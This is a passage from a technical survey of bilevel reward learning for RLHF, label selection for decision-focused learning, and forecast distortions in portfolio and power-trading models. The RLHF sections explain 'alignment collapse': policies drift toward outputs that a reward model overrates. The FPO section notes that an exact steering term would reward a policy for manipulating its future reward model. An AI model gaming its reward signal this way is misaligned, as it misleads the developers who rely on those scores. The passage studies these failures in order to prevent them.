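Yang and colleagues also found that a reward model can predict preferences less accurately and still produce a better policy. In the Atari game BeamRider, their reward model predicted preferences correctly only about 54 percent of the time, compared with about 85 percent for a model trained in the usual alternating way. Yet their policy scored 8,460 on average, compared with 6,125 for the other model's policy. They believe the policy term in the hypergradient helps find rewards that lead to better policies. The two accuracy figures may not be directly comparable, because a policy that plays equally well in every game produces pairs that are hard to rank. The scores also varied widely over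 the five runs, with a spread of about 1,990 for their method.

### Avoiding the inner derivative

Implicit differentiation works if the inner problem has a single best policy that changes smoothly with the reward. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, point out that reinforcement learning does not have the convexity that usually guarantees this. They search over the reward and the policy together and penalize any policy that falls short of the best one for the current reward:

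F(π) − λ·(highest value of any policy under r̂ − value of π under r̂).

A larger λ forces π closer to the inner optimum. Shen and colleagues also propose a penalty based on the Bellman error.

In the three-action example, the policy that maximizes this expression for a given r̂ is the softmax of r̂ + r/λ, where the r/λ term shifts probability slightly toward actions with higher true rewards. The gradient for an action is λ times the difference between its probability under this policy and under the original softmax, and computing it requires no second derivatives. With λ = 10, the gradients are 0.135, 0.007 and −0.142. With λ = 100, they are 0.136, 0.014 and −0.151, almost the same as the exact values.

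Shen and colleagues solve the inner problem again for every reward update, which takes a lot of computation. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, instead update the reward, both policies and their value estimates at every iteration, with the smallest step size for the reward. They also shrink the entropy bonus over time, so that the method approaches a solution to the original problem, which has no entropy bonus.

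They give the first proof that an algorithm for this original problem reaches a point where the hypergradient is zero, though that point may not be the best reward. The guaranteed rate is slow. After k steps, the bound on the squared hypergradient shrinks like k^(−1/10), so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many steps. With a fixed entropy bonus, the bound shrinks like k^(−1/3), and halving it takes eight times as many. In experiments on a small grid and on a language model that writes cheerful tweets, their method found better solutions than the alternatives they tried.

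For language models, it is possible to remove the inner problem altogether. Developers usually penalize a policy for moving away from its starting point π₀. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy for a reward r̂ is then proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β), and solving for the reward gives

r̂(y) = β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant.

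The constant cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, so the policy alone determines the predicted preference. The SAIL method (Ding et al., 2024) uses this substitution to turn the human-feedback problem into a single optimization over policies. The policy generates pairs of answers, a judge compares them, and training makes the judge's preferences more probable under the formula.

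SAIL performed well in experiments, but there was no proof that it finds the best policy for its objective. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show why this is difficult to prove in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*. They can guarantee that the objective has a single smooth peak only if the policy stays close to its starting point. They therefore add another KL penalty, which pulls the policy toward a fixed reference policy. If the penalty is strong enough, training converges to the highest value of the new objective within the allowed range of parameters. The number of samples needed for an error of ε grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε.

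The proof covers log-linear policies, which correspond to training only the last layer of a language model. It also doesn't change what the objective measures, so the policy that maximizes the penalized preference likelihood may still not have the highest true return. A strong penalty keeps that policy close to the reference policy.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

The bilevel formulation assumes that the policy reaches its optimum under the learned reward, but developers often stop training language models after a few passes through the prompts. How quickly the policy improves therefore also matters.

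Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, compare two properties of a reward model. Accuracy is the share of output pairs that it ranks correctly. Reward variance is the variance of its scores over the outputs that the current policy generates. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

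This holds for the true reward as well as the learned one, and however accurate the reward model is.

For example, take a policy that chooses actions 1 and 2 equally often and action 3 almost never. Learned rewards of (1, 0.99, 0) rank all three actions correctly, but their variance under this policy is only 0.000025, because the two common actions have nearly the same reward. Rewards of (1, 0, 0.5) rank actions 2 and 3 in the wrong order, but their variance is 0.25. The push toward action 1 is initially 100 times as strong with the less accurate rewards.

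Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can take arbitrarily long to improve when trained with a perfectly accurate reward model. It can improve quickly with one that ranks almost every pair of outputs incorrectly, if that model gives one good output a much higher score than the others. The best reward model also depends on the policy, since two policies may rarely generate the same outputs. Both proofs assume a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each output.

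Razin and colleagues tested the theory with a language model of 2.8 billion parameters. A strong existing reward model served as the true reward, and they trained five others on different mixtures of preference data. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order. They put all the reward models on the same scale before comparing them. The table shows how each property correlated with the policy's improvement after one pass through the prompts.

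| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain in learned reward | Correlation with gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on outputs from an existing dataset | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and overall accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The negative correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which was designed to have perfect accuracy and low variance. Razin and colleagues note that the pattern depends on which models are compared, so it does not mean that accuracy is harmful. The average of accuracy and variance predicted the gain in true reward best. In another test, with publicly available reward models, training with the highest-variance model increased that model's own scores the most, but the model was too inaccurate to raise the true reward as much.

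For the first few passes, training on some of the learned rewards improved the policy faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the true reward earned by policies trained on the learned models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. A developer who judges reward models after a short run might therefore choose one that does badly later. Accuracy matters more when a system generates several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. In that case, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, whatever its variance.

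### When the policy shapes the next reward model

PARL chooses the reward by accounting for how the policy will respond. In repeated RLHF, the policy's outputs also become training data for the next reward model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) considers this opposite order, in which the policy moves first and the reward model then adapts to the policy's outputs.

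If θ are the policy's parameters and φ∗(θ) are the reward parameters after retraining, the gradient of the policy's objective J(θ, φ∗(θ)) is

∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)·(dφ∗/dθ).

Standard training uses only ∂J/∂θ, which treats the reward model as fixed. The rest of the gradient is the steering term, which describes how the policy's current outputs change later rewards. Gauthier and colleagues argue that leaving it out can cause "alignment collapse", in which the policy moves toward outputs that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those outputs reinforces the errors instead of removing them.

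Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds the steering term back. The exact term requires inverting a large Hessian, so they derive a simpler correction. For a reward model trained on squared error, it adds this to the score of an output y:

−κ·(r̂(y) − r(y))·‖∇r̂(y)‖²,

where κ sets the strength and ∇r̂(y) is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward parameters. The correction lowers the scores of overrated outputs and raises those of underrated ones. It is largest where a single training example would change the score most. In the three-action example, with a separate parameter for each action, the squared gradient is 1. Setting κ to 1 then turns the learned rewards (0.6, 0.9, 0) into the true ones (1, 0.8, 0).

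Anyone who could calculate this correction would already know the true reward, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose a lookahead variant that estimates the error from two successive versions of the reward model. If retraining lowered an output's score, the earlier score was probably too high.

The simplification also changes the policy's incentives. The exact steering term favours any output that would make the retrained reward model score the policy's outputs higher overall. This could include outputs that cause the model to overrate others. The simpler correction depends only on the error in the output's own score, so it does not create that incentive.

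In a small simulation with a known true reward, ordinary training first moved toward the best policy and then drifted away, while FPO reached it. Misspecification mattered here too, since the drift was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, and a larger reward model often reduced it.

They also trained a language model with one billion parameters, using another model's preferences in place of human ones. A third model compared the results on 817 questions about common misconceptions. The win rate in the table excludes ties.

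| Version of FPO | Wins over standard training | Losses | Ties | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction based on the judge's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The larger gain is not a fair estimate of what FPO would achieve in practice, because that version used the preference judge to select outputs and standard training did not. The lookahead version, which did not use the judge this way, had a much smaller advantage, and nearly half of its comparisons were ties.

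### What can serve as the outer objective?

A usable outer objective F has to depend on something the learned reward cannot change. If F were the policy's average learned reward, adding 1 to every reward would raise F by 1 without changing behaviour. Preference likelihood is better because it depends on people's answers. But when the policy determines which outputs people compare, training can raise the likelihood by making the comparisons easier.

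A collection of good examples is another option. Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, choose the reward whose policy makes the examples in a dataset most probable. If the examples follow a bell curve with variance σ² around the right answer, and the inner problem includes an entropy bonus of strength β, the best reward in the family they consider for an output ŷ and an example y is

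−β/(2σ²)·(ŷ − y)².

The noisier the examples are, the less the reward penalizes departing from any one of them. This objective doesn't need a true reward, but it trains the policy to reproduce the examples, including any systematic mistakes in them.

The closest substitute for the true return is a direct evaluation of what the new policy does. People could rate its outputs, or an automatic test could check whether a program runs or a robot reaches its goal. Random errors in these evaluations tend to average out, but a systematic error becomes part of the objective. Suppose the evaluator in the three-action example rates action 3 at 1.2, when its true value is 0. The hypergradient becomes 0.062, −0.120 and 0.057, so training raises the reward of the worst action. With enough training, the policy would choose that action almost every time.

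The outer score would rise throughout, so it could not reveal the mistake. To find it, developers need an evaluation that is not used in training, from people or tests unlikely to make the same error. BARFI's primary reward needs this check as much as human ratings do, because a robot can reach its goal every time and still break things on the way.

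## Which labels are worth paying for if only the decision matters?

Every method so far learns from labels, such as the true costs for an example or a person's rating of an outcome. Labels can be expensive when a retailer has to pay customers to answer a survey or a developer has to pay people to compare outputs. Some labels improve a forecast but cannot change the decision, so a buyer who cares only about the decision can skip them. In simulations, skipping them led to better decisions for the same number of labels, though mostly on problems that suited the method. The method's guarantees assume that each label reveals a whole cost vector, and a human comparison reveals much less.

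### When more labels cannot change the decision

Liu describes the stopping rule using a confidence region, a ball around the forecast that contains the true average cost vector with high probability. If the ball's radius is smaller than the forecast's distance to degeneracy (its distance from the nearest change of decision), every cost vector in the ball leads to the same decision. More labels for that example could improve the forecast but could not change the solver's decision.

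Suppose the courier robot from earlier serves two customers, who may value deliveries and collections differently. The robot switches from the delivery run to the collection run when the weight on deliveries, a, falls below half the weight on collections, b. The distance from an estimate (a, b) to this boundary is |2a − b|/√5. The first customer's estimated weights, (1, 1), are 0.447 from the boundary, and the second's, (0.6, 1), are 0.089 from it. If the true weights are known to lie within 0.2 of each estimate, the robot's choice is settled for the first customer but not for the second.

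A confidence radius typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. If the radius is 0.2 after 25 labels, the first customer's decision was already settled after 6, while the second customer's will take 126 in total. A buyer who looked only at the radius would treat the two customers alike.

The rule is conservative, since only errors toward the boundary can change the decision. It also doesn't account for how large the loss from a wrong decision would be. With a radius of 0.2 around (0.6, 1), the delivery run could be worse than the collection run by at most 0.25. Someone willing to accept that loss could stop buying labels before the decision is settled.

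### Requesting labels near the boundary

Liu and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called MBAL-SPO, for examples that arrive one at a time with their features visible and their costs hidden. In their revision of November 2026, it works as follows:

1. Buy labels for a fixed number of warm-up examples and fit a first predictor.
2. Take further examples in batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Request an example's label only if the forecast's distance to degeneracy is below a threshold.
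3. At the end of the batch, find the predictor with the lowest loss on that batch's labels, searching only among the predictors still under consideration.
4. Discard every predictor whose loss exceeds the lowest by more than a set amount, called the slack.
5. Update the threshold and the slack, and begin the next batch with no labels.

Labels from earlier batches affect later batches only by determining which predictors step 4 has already discarded. Steps 3 and 4 average the loss over the whole batch, counting skipped examples as zero.

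The threshold acts as the confidence radius. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the threshold is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the batch size and the slack to the square root, so a 16-fold larger batch halves the threshold and cuts the slack to a quarter. The threshold scales with the square root of the slack because the theory assumes that an excess loss of s allows a forecast error of at most about √s.

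Under the decision loss, skipping labels doesn't bias the comparison between predictors if all the remaining predictors make the same decision on each skipped example, because the example then adds the same amount to every predictor's loss. Under a surrogate loss such as squared error or SPO+, two predictors can make the same decision and still have different losses, so the guarantees for surrogates need further assumptions.

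### How many labels the theory saves

For direct training on the decision loss, Liu and colleagues prove that after T examples, MBAL-SPO satisfies the same kind of risk bound as ordinary training with T/4 labelled examples. The main conditions are:

- Each refit finds the exact minimum of the decision loss, which can be intractable.
- A predictor with a small excess decision loss makes forecasts close to those of some optimal predictor.
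- The average costs are bounded, the noise has thin tails, and the predictors cannot produce arbitrarily complex patterns of decisions.

The number of labels depends on the margin condition, which limits how often the best decision is nearly tied with another. For a stream of T examples and a margin exponent α below 4, the expected number of labels grows at most like T^(1−α/4), apart from logarithmic factors. If T grows 16-fold, this bound grows about 8-fold for α = 1, 4-fold for α = 2 and 2-fold for α = 3. For α of 4 or more, the bound grows logarithmically.

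Here the margin condition must hold for every optimal predictor. This is restrictive because shrinking a forecast moves it closer to the boundary without changing the decision. Weights of (0.1, 0.1) lead to the same run as (1, 1) but are only 0.045 from the boundary. If the model class includes ever smaller copies of the best predictor, the condition fails.

For surrogate losses, the guaranteed reduction in labels is smaller. Liu and colleagues assume a well-specified linear model and show that the number of labels needed for an excess surrogate loss of ε grows like 1/ε, the same order as for ordinary training. MBAL-SPO can still need fewer labels if examples near the boundary carry much more information about the model's coefficients than typical examples. Their sufficient condition for this under squared error excludes linear models with a freely estimated intercept.

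They construct a case that meets this condition. In it, 99.5 percent of examples have very small feature values, so their costs contain little information about the coefficients. Most of the useful information comes from rare examples with large values, some of which lie close to a boundary. At one target accuracy, MBAL-SPO needs at most 75,338 labels, while ordinary least squares needs at least 199,620. But the guarantee for MBAL-SPO requires a stream of about 4.3 billion unlabelled examples.

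### Simulated routes and prices

The experiments used much shorter streams. Liu and colleagues compared MBAL-SPO with ordinary training on the same number of labels, taken without selection. They averaged the results over 30 trials. In the route problems, a linear model could match the true average costs exactly. Most examples had an obvious best route, and the rest were near a boundary.

In the pricing problem, a retailer chose among three prices for each of three items, and each label gave the revenue for all nine combinations of item and price. Demand was an exponential function of the customer's features, so the linear model was misspecified. One item brought in almost no revenue, so the problem was simpler than it looks.

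The table shows the avoidable part of the decision loss, measured against the best decision for the true average costs. The ratio is the loss with unselected labels divided by the loss with selected ones.

| Problem | Training loss | Labels | Loss, selected labels | Loss, unselected labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3 grid | SPO+ | 5,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 109 × 10⁻⁶ | 108 |
| 3-by-3 grid | Squared error | 5,000 | 0.06 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.31 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.2 |
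| 5-by-5 grid | SPO+ | 5,000 | 180 × 10⁻⁶ | 299 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 |
| 5-by-5 grid | Squared error | 5,000 | 22 × 10⁻⁶ | 36 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 |
| Pricing | SPO+ | 1,050 | 0.018 | 0.160 | 9.1 |
| Pricing | Squared error | 288 | 3.10 | 2.49 | 0.8 |

Selecting labels helped in every row except the last, where the difference could be due to chance. In the pricing problem with SPO+, MBAL-SPO selected about 47 percent of the available customers for labeling.

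On both grids, the choice of loss mattered more than the choice of labels. Least squares with unselected labels led to better decisions than SPO+ with selected ones, as theory suggests for well-specified models. SPO+ did far better than squared error in the pricing problem, where the model was misspecified, but SPO+ also had more labels there.

The ratios probably overstate what a typical user would gain. Liu and colleagues chose each simulated problem from a short list, partly by how far MBAL-SPO outperformed ordinary training in preliminary runs. They also tuned the threshold and slack on separate simulated data, which the label counts do not include. The final trials used fresh data, which prevents overfitting to particular examples but does not make the problems more representative.

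### Comparing directions instead of distances

MBAL-SPO has to find the distance to degeneracy of every forecast, which can be slow if the feasible set has many corners. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design*, avoid this calculation by using the fact that a forecast's length does not affect the decision. They start with a finite list of candidate predictors and a finite list of feature vectors to choose from. For each feature vector x, they measure

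directional disagreement = the largest value of ‖h₁(x)/‖h₁(x)‖ − h₂(x)/‖h₂(x)‖‖ over pairs of remaining predictors h₁ and h₂.

The more the predictors' outputs differ in direction at a feature vector x, the more likely the method is to request its label. It gives less weight to labels from feature vectors it chooses often, so that the average loss reflects the original population. It also discards predictors whose decision loss is too high. The method needs a solver to calculate the decision loss, but not to choose what to label.

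Three pairs of forecasts for the courier robot show what this measure captures.

| Forecasts of the two predictors | Ordinary distance | Directional disagreement | Do the decisions differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (2, 2) | 1.41 | 0 | No |
| (1, 1) and (5, 1) | 4.00 | 0.58 | No |
| (0.6, 1) and (0.4, 1) | 0.20 | 0.16 | Yes |

Ordinary distance ranks the third pair last, although it is the only pair whose label could change the decision. Directional disagreement correctly ignores the first pair but ranks the second above the third, because it doesn't depend on where the boundary lies. The distance to degeneracy would identify the third pair, since both of its forecasts are only 0.089 from the boundary.

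Wan and colleagues prove an early-stopping theorem under two assumptions. The first is that every forecast keeps a minimum angle from the boundaries, which they can ensure by replacing forecasts that are too close with others that lead to the same decision. The second, the suboptimality gap, is that every non-optimal predictor has an expected decision loss at least α above the lowest. (This α is an amount of loss, not the margin exponent.) With high probability, only optimal predictors remain after a finite number of labels, which grows roughly like 1/α². A finite list of predictors always has some gap, but if the gap is tiny, the theorem may require a very large number of labels.

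The theorem also states that a method that ignores decisions can fail to discard a bad predictor, however many labels it collects. The proof uses two forecasts that are equally far from the true average but lead to different decisions, so squared error cannot distinguish them. Its example has only one feature vector to label, so every selection rule makes the same choice, and the decision-focused method's advantage comes entirely from discarding predictors by decision loss instead of squared error.

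Wan and colleagues separated the two effects in a test using records from more than 60,000 patients, where the decision was whether to diagnose cardiovascular disease. They grouped the patients into 15 types and trained five linear predictors on 10 to 10,000 patients. Each method then acquired labels to find the best of the five. The table shows how much the chosen predictor's decision loss exceeded the best predictor's, averaged over 100 trials.

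| Cost of a missed case relative to a false alarm | Directional selection, decision loss | Distance selection, decision loss | Directional selection, squared error | Distance selection, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47% | 2.56% | 3.20% | 3.13% |
| 3 | 0.29% | 0.26% | 10.27% | 10.45% |
| 5 | 0.00% | 2.43% | 18.15% | 16.07% |
| 10 | 0.00% | 3.00% | 22.51% | 21.74% |

Most of the improvement came from discarding predictors by decision loss. At a cost ratio of 10, this reduced the excess from about 22 percent to 3 percent, and directional selection removed the rest. With squared error, directional selection made little difference. The test does not show that the method can train a good predictor from few labels, because the candidates included one already trained on 10,000 patients.

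A second test assigned five writing tasks, such as summarizing and translating, to four language models. The most capable model, ChatGPT-5, could be assigned only one task, and the others up to two each. People rated the models' outputs for 50 short texts on a scale from 1 to 5. Directional selection with the decision loss again led to the best decisions. The squared-error methods predicted scores well but did not arrive at the predictor that gave the best assignment.

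ChatGPT-5 had the highest average score for summaries, but the best plan uses it for translation, where the other models are much weaker. More labels for its summaries would make that score more precise but would not change the plan, so they have no value here.

### From cost vectors to preferences

Liu proposes applying the same principle to reward learning. When human judgements are expensive, developers should favour prompts for which plausible reward models lead to different actions, not just differently scaled scores. Liu cites Wan and colleagues in support, but their human labels were scores rather than preferences. Each label in the language-model test consists of 20 scores, one for each pairing of a task with a model. Neither Liu's tutorial nor the papers on MBAL-SPO and directional selection test the proposal with human preferences.

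A preference provides much less information. If a customer prefers the delivery run to the collection run, the answer is evidence only that 2a is greater than b, and it may be wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a customer with weights (1, 1) prefers the delivery run 73 percent of the time, and one with weights (0.6, 1) prefers it 55 percent of the time. For the observed share to be two standard errors above one half, the first case needs about 15 answers and the second about 400. The examples closest to the boundary therefore need the most comparisons, but mistakes on them also lose the least. Choosing the wrong run loses 0.2 in the second case and 1 in the first.

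Developers also have to choose which outputs to compare. Suppose they ask the customer to compare one delivery with one collection. If the customer reliably prefers the delivery, then a is greater than b, which settles the choice of run when both weights are positive. If the customer prefers the collection, either run could still be better. Asking the customer to compare the two runs shows directly which is better. Neither selection method helps developers choose what to compare, because both assume that a label reveals the entire cost vector.

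The directional measure needs another change before it can work with reward models. Adding a constant to every score changes the direction of the score vector without affecting preferences or decisions. For example, two reward models that score a pair of answers (1, 0) and (11, 10) lead to the same choice, yet their directional disagreement is 0.72. Subtracting each model's average score turns both vectors into (0.5, −0.5), which reduces the disagreement to zero.

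### How the rule can stop too early

The stopping rule can select the wrong decision if its radius is too small. Suppose the estimated weights are (1, 1) and the claimed radius is 0.2, but the true weights are (0.4, 1), which are 0.6 away. The rule selects the delivery run, although the collection run is better by 0.2. It then stops requesting labels for that customer, so the mistake can persist.

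Liu warns that the right radius depends on both the training loss and the model class. Formulas for randomly sampled data may also be wrong once earlier labels influence which ones to collect next. Checking the rule after every label adds to the risk, because a region with a 5 percent chance of missing the truth at each check has a higher chance of missing it at least once over repeated checks.

In experiments with MBAL-SPO, the advantage of selecting labels was sensitive to the threshold. On the 5-by-5 grid with SPO+, the ratio in favour of selected labels was 1.58 in a separate set of ten trials with 3,000 labels. Halving the threshold removed the advantage, reducing the ratio to 0.60, with a 90 percent interval from 0.30 to 1.56. Doubling the threshold gave a ratio of 1.74. Liu and colleagues note that overestimating the distance to degeneracy has a similar effect to a low threshold, because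 the algorithm then skips labels that it should request. A shortcut that checks only some of the neighbouring corners can cause this overestimate.

Even a correctly calculated radius can mislead if the model is wrong. In the earlier example of a straight line through five points, route B costs 0.5 more than route A at x = 1, but the least-squares line predicts that it costs 0.1 less. More data narrows the uncertainty around this prediction rather than around the true difference. Once the uncertainty falls below 0.1, the rule selects B, the wrong route.

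Selecting labels can also move the error to other inputs. Suppose the driver buys new labels only where the predicted difference is between -2.2 and 2.2, that is, at x = 1 and x = 2. Both true differences are 0.5, so a line fitted to these labels alone is flat at 0.5. The driver now chooses correctly at x = 1 but takes A at x = 0, where B is cheaper by 1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that when the model is misspecified, selection can change which predictor is best, and they do not claim a general benefit in that case.

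Directional selection can miss an error that all the candidates share. If every remaining predictor gives a customer weights of (1, 1), their predictions don't differ, so the method never selects that customer for labeling, whatever the true weights are. A buyer can guard against this by spending part of the budget on randomly chosen examples, including ones the rule would skip. A consistent pattern in the forecast errors on those examples would suggest that the rule stopped too early.

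## What is lost when a predictor is trained for one decision?

A predictor trained for one decision may be unfit for any other use. The decision loss depends only on the choice a forecast leads to, so many very different forecasts have the same loss. Some stop working when the options, constraints or goal change, and some are useless as descriptions of the world. Researchers have found such distortions in models for portfolios, power trading and cancer treatment. The available remedies reduce these distortions but require more data, more computation or a good guess about how people will use the predictor later.

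### What the decision loss leaves open

Suppose routes A, B and C actually take 10, 9 and 30 minutes. The table gives the decision loss of three sets of forecasts in the original problem and in two altered versions.

| Forecasts for A, B and C | All three routes open | Route B closes | A 15-minute train is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20, 18, 60 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 30, 9, 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

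All three sets of forecasts lead the driver to the best choice in the original problem. The doubled forecasts fail once the driver compares them with the train's time, which is in real minutes. The last set fails when B closes, because it ranks A and C in the wrong order, which did not matter while B was available.

A new constraint can cause the same kind of failure. Forecasts of 5, 4.5 and 15 minutes also lead the driver to choose route B. But if the driver has to arrive within 8 minutes, these forecasts make both A and B look fast enough, when neither is.

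Training on many days narrows the range of equally good predictors, since the same parameters have to produce the right choice every day. It still cannot determine the scale of the forecasts, because doubling all of them doesn't change which of these routes is chosen.

### Inflated forecasts and concentrated portfolios

Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, examined what a decision-focused predictor learns about stocks. The solver chooses portfolio weights w that maximize

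μ̂·w − λwᵀΣw,

where μ̂ contains the forecast returns, Σ is the covariance matrix of returns, and λ is the investor's aversion to risk. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The predictor was a four-layer network that used the previous 60 days of returns, with data on the Dow 30 and S&P 100 stocks from 2010 to 2024.

When no stock could make up more than a tenth of the portfolio, decision-focused training produced portfolios of exactly ten stocks, the fewest possible, at every level of risk aversion. Training on squared error produced portfolios that averaged between 11.1 and 11.8 stocks. Without a cap, decision-focused portfolios held a single stock even when λ was 5, while squared-error portfolios held four. The decision-focused forecasts were too high for stocks in the portfolio and too low for the rest.

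Lee and colleagues explain this bias with a simpler problem that has no constraints on the weights. There, the gradient of the investor's objective with respect to the forecast is

(1/2λ)·Σ⁻¹(μ − μ̂),

where μ contains the true returns. Squared error treats each stock's error separately, while this gradient combines the errors according to how the stocks move together. However, the gradient is zero only when μ̂ equals μ, so an exact forecast is still the only optimum in the simpler problem. The constraints offer a more direct explanation. Once a stock's weight is zero, lowering its forecast further changes nothing, and once a stock reaches its cap, neither does raising its forecast.

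Wang and Hasuike (2026), in *Decision-Induced Ranking Explains Prediction Inflation and Excessive Turnover in SPO-Based Portfolio Optimization*, found a similar inflation with the SPO+ loss. They used a linear predictor and added a trading cost to the solver's objective:

r̂·w − λwᵀΣw − κ·(total change in the weights since last month).

Here r̂ is the return forecast and κ is 0.005. They tested the method on the stocks in the Dow index and on two groups of exchange-traded funds, rebalancing monthly from 2020 to 2026. The SPO+ forecasts varied far more than actual returns or two-stage forecasts did.

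The forecasts can still be useful because the solver in effect ranks assets. If an asset's score is its forecast minus its marginal risk and trading cost, the optimality conditions require every asset in the portfolio to have the same score and no asset outside it to have a higher one. But the scale of the forecasts matters, because multiplying them all by 10 has the same effect as dividing λ and κ by 10. Inflated forecasts therefore weaken the protection against risk and trading costs.

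Part of the inflation may come from the shape of the SPO+ loss. In the two-route example, exaggerating the gap between the routes raises this loss only when the forecast picks the wrong route. Each predictor had just nine months of training data and separate coefficients for every asset, so there may have been too few examples with wrong picks to limit the exaggeration.

The table shows monthly turnover (the share of the portfolio that changes each month) with λ at 0.1. The Sharpe ratio is the annual return divided by its volatility.

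| Method | Turnover: Dow stocks | Turnover: broad funds | Turnover: sector funds | Sharpe ratio: Dow stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO+ | 96% | 84% | 90% | −0.01 |
| SPO+, forecasts clipped to ±10% | 59% | 56% | 55% | 0.09 |
| SPO+, forecasts rescaled to ±10% | 96% | 83% | 89% | −0.13 |
| SPO+, one tenth of each change made | 10% | 9% | 9% | 0.64 |
| SPO+, rescaled, one tenth of each change made | 9% | 8% | 9% | 0.80 |
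| Two-stage training | 93% | 83% | 90% | 0.10 |
| Historical averages, no predictor | 22% | 19% | 20% | 0.54 |

Raising λ to 50 barely changed the turnover with SPO+. Wang and Hasuike link this turnover to SPO+ training, but two-stage training had nearly the same turnover. In this comparison, the inflated forecasts are specific to SPO+, but noisy monthly forecasts seem to be enough to cause the heavy trading.

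Making only a tenth of each recommended change cut turnover the most and greatly improved the Sharpe ratio. But the slow-moving portfolios began with equal amounts of every asset and stayed diversified for a long time, so the improvement does not show that the SPO+ ranking is valuable. Wang and Hasuike did not apply the same rule to two-stage forecasts or report results for an equal-weight portfolio.

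### What changed inside the networks

Wen, Abeel and de Weerdt (2025), in *Performance and interaction assessment of neural network architectures and bivariate smart predict-then-optimize*, looked for the effect of the decision loss in the parameters of neural networks used for power trading. In their problem, a wind farm must decide how much electricity to sell in advance at a known price, and it sells the rest later at the market price. One network predicts the market price and another predicts how much electricity the farm will generate. The data covered 2015 to 2018, with 143 features per decision.

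Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights and then adds constants called biases. Wen and colleagues compared networks trained on squared error with networks trained on the decision loss, layer by layer. In six-layer networks, the weights were similar and the main differences were in the biases. The researchers conclude that both kinds of network learn much the same patterns from the features. But the experiments used fixed random seeds, so if each pair of networks had the same starting weights, some of the similarity may instead come from those starting weights.

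The forecasts shifted considerably. Training only the price network on the decision loss moved its average error from −0.08 to 1.74 in the study's scaled units, and doing the same with only the generation network moved its average error from −0.02 to 0.50. The market price was above the advance price in about 90 percent of cases, so forecasting it higher would usually not have changed the decision.

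The decision loss was correlated with errors in the generation forecast (0.61) but not with errors in the price forecast (−0.01). Generation limits how much electricity the farm can deliver, so a forecast that is too high can lead it to promise electricity it does not have. Training both networks on the decision loss did not always produce the best decisions.

### Keeping the forecast close to the data

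Adding a prediction-error term to the decision loss is the simplest remedy. If the term has a small weight, it selects the most accurate predictor among those that lead to equally good decisions.

In the earlier five-point example, the least-squares line has a total squared error of 31.3 but leads to one wrong choice. The line −2.16 + 2.17x has an error of 31.34 and leads to the right choice every time. Minimizing a mixed loss would give a line close to this one, so in this case better decisions add almost nothing to the error. However, at x = 1, where the least-squares line leads to the wrong choice, the new line predicts a difference of only 0.01. The accuracy term has pulled the forecast almost to the decision boundary, and a slightly different sample could move it to the wrong side.

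Lee and colleagues trained predictors on a weighted sum of the decision loss and the squared error, with weights α and 1 − α, and tried five values of α from 0 to 1. A mixture of the two had the highest Sharpe ratio in six of eight combinations of stock index and risk aversion. For the Dow 30 with risk aversion λ = 0.5, the ratio was 0.53 with squared error alone, 1.30 with an equal mixture and 0.64 with the decision loss alone. But the best α ranged from 0.25 to 0.75 across those six cases, so α needs tuning. The squared-error term also requires the true costs, which are missing when the data contain only the best decisions.

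A warm start trains the predictor on squared error first and then switches to the decision loss. This works partly because the decision loss is flat once the decisions are right, so further training changes the predictor little. The starting point therefore influences which of many equally good predictors training reaches.

In the Delft study, a warm start improved decisions and reduced average training time from 1.23 hours to 0.79. Most of the benefit came from warm-starting the generation network, whose accuracy determines whether the farm can deliver what it has committed to. A warm start also requires the true costs, and nothing in the later training keeps the forecasts accurate.

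### Training for several tasks

Training on several problems at once also narrows the choice of forecasts. The forecasts 30, 9 and 10 would no longer be acceptable if some training trips excluded route B. In *Multi-Task Predict-then-Optimize*, Tang and Khalil (2022) trained one predictor of travel costs for several shortest-path problems and several tours through 15 to 22 locations. All the problems used the same 30-point network and therefore the same costs. The loss was the sum of the tasks' decision-focused losses, and some versions weighted these losses, adjusting the weights during training so that no task dominated.

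With 100 training examples, the best method combined adjustable weights with a squared-error term. Two-stage training predicted costs more accurately but led to clearly worse decisions. Training on more tasks improved the results further, especially for the tours. With 1,000 examples, training on several tasks was no longer better than training a separate predictor for each.

The extra tasks also add solver calls, since each example must be solved for every task. The adjustable weights offset some of this by making training converge faster. Tang and Khalil tested the predictors on new data for the same tasks, so their results do not show how well such a predictor would handle a route or constraint that was not in training.

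### Training for a range of rewards

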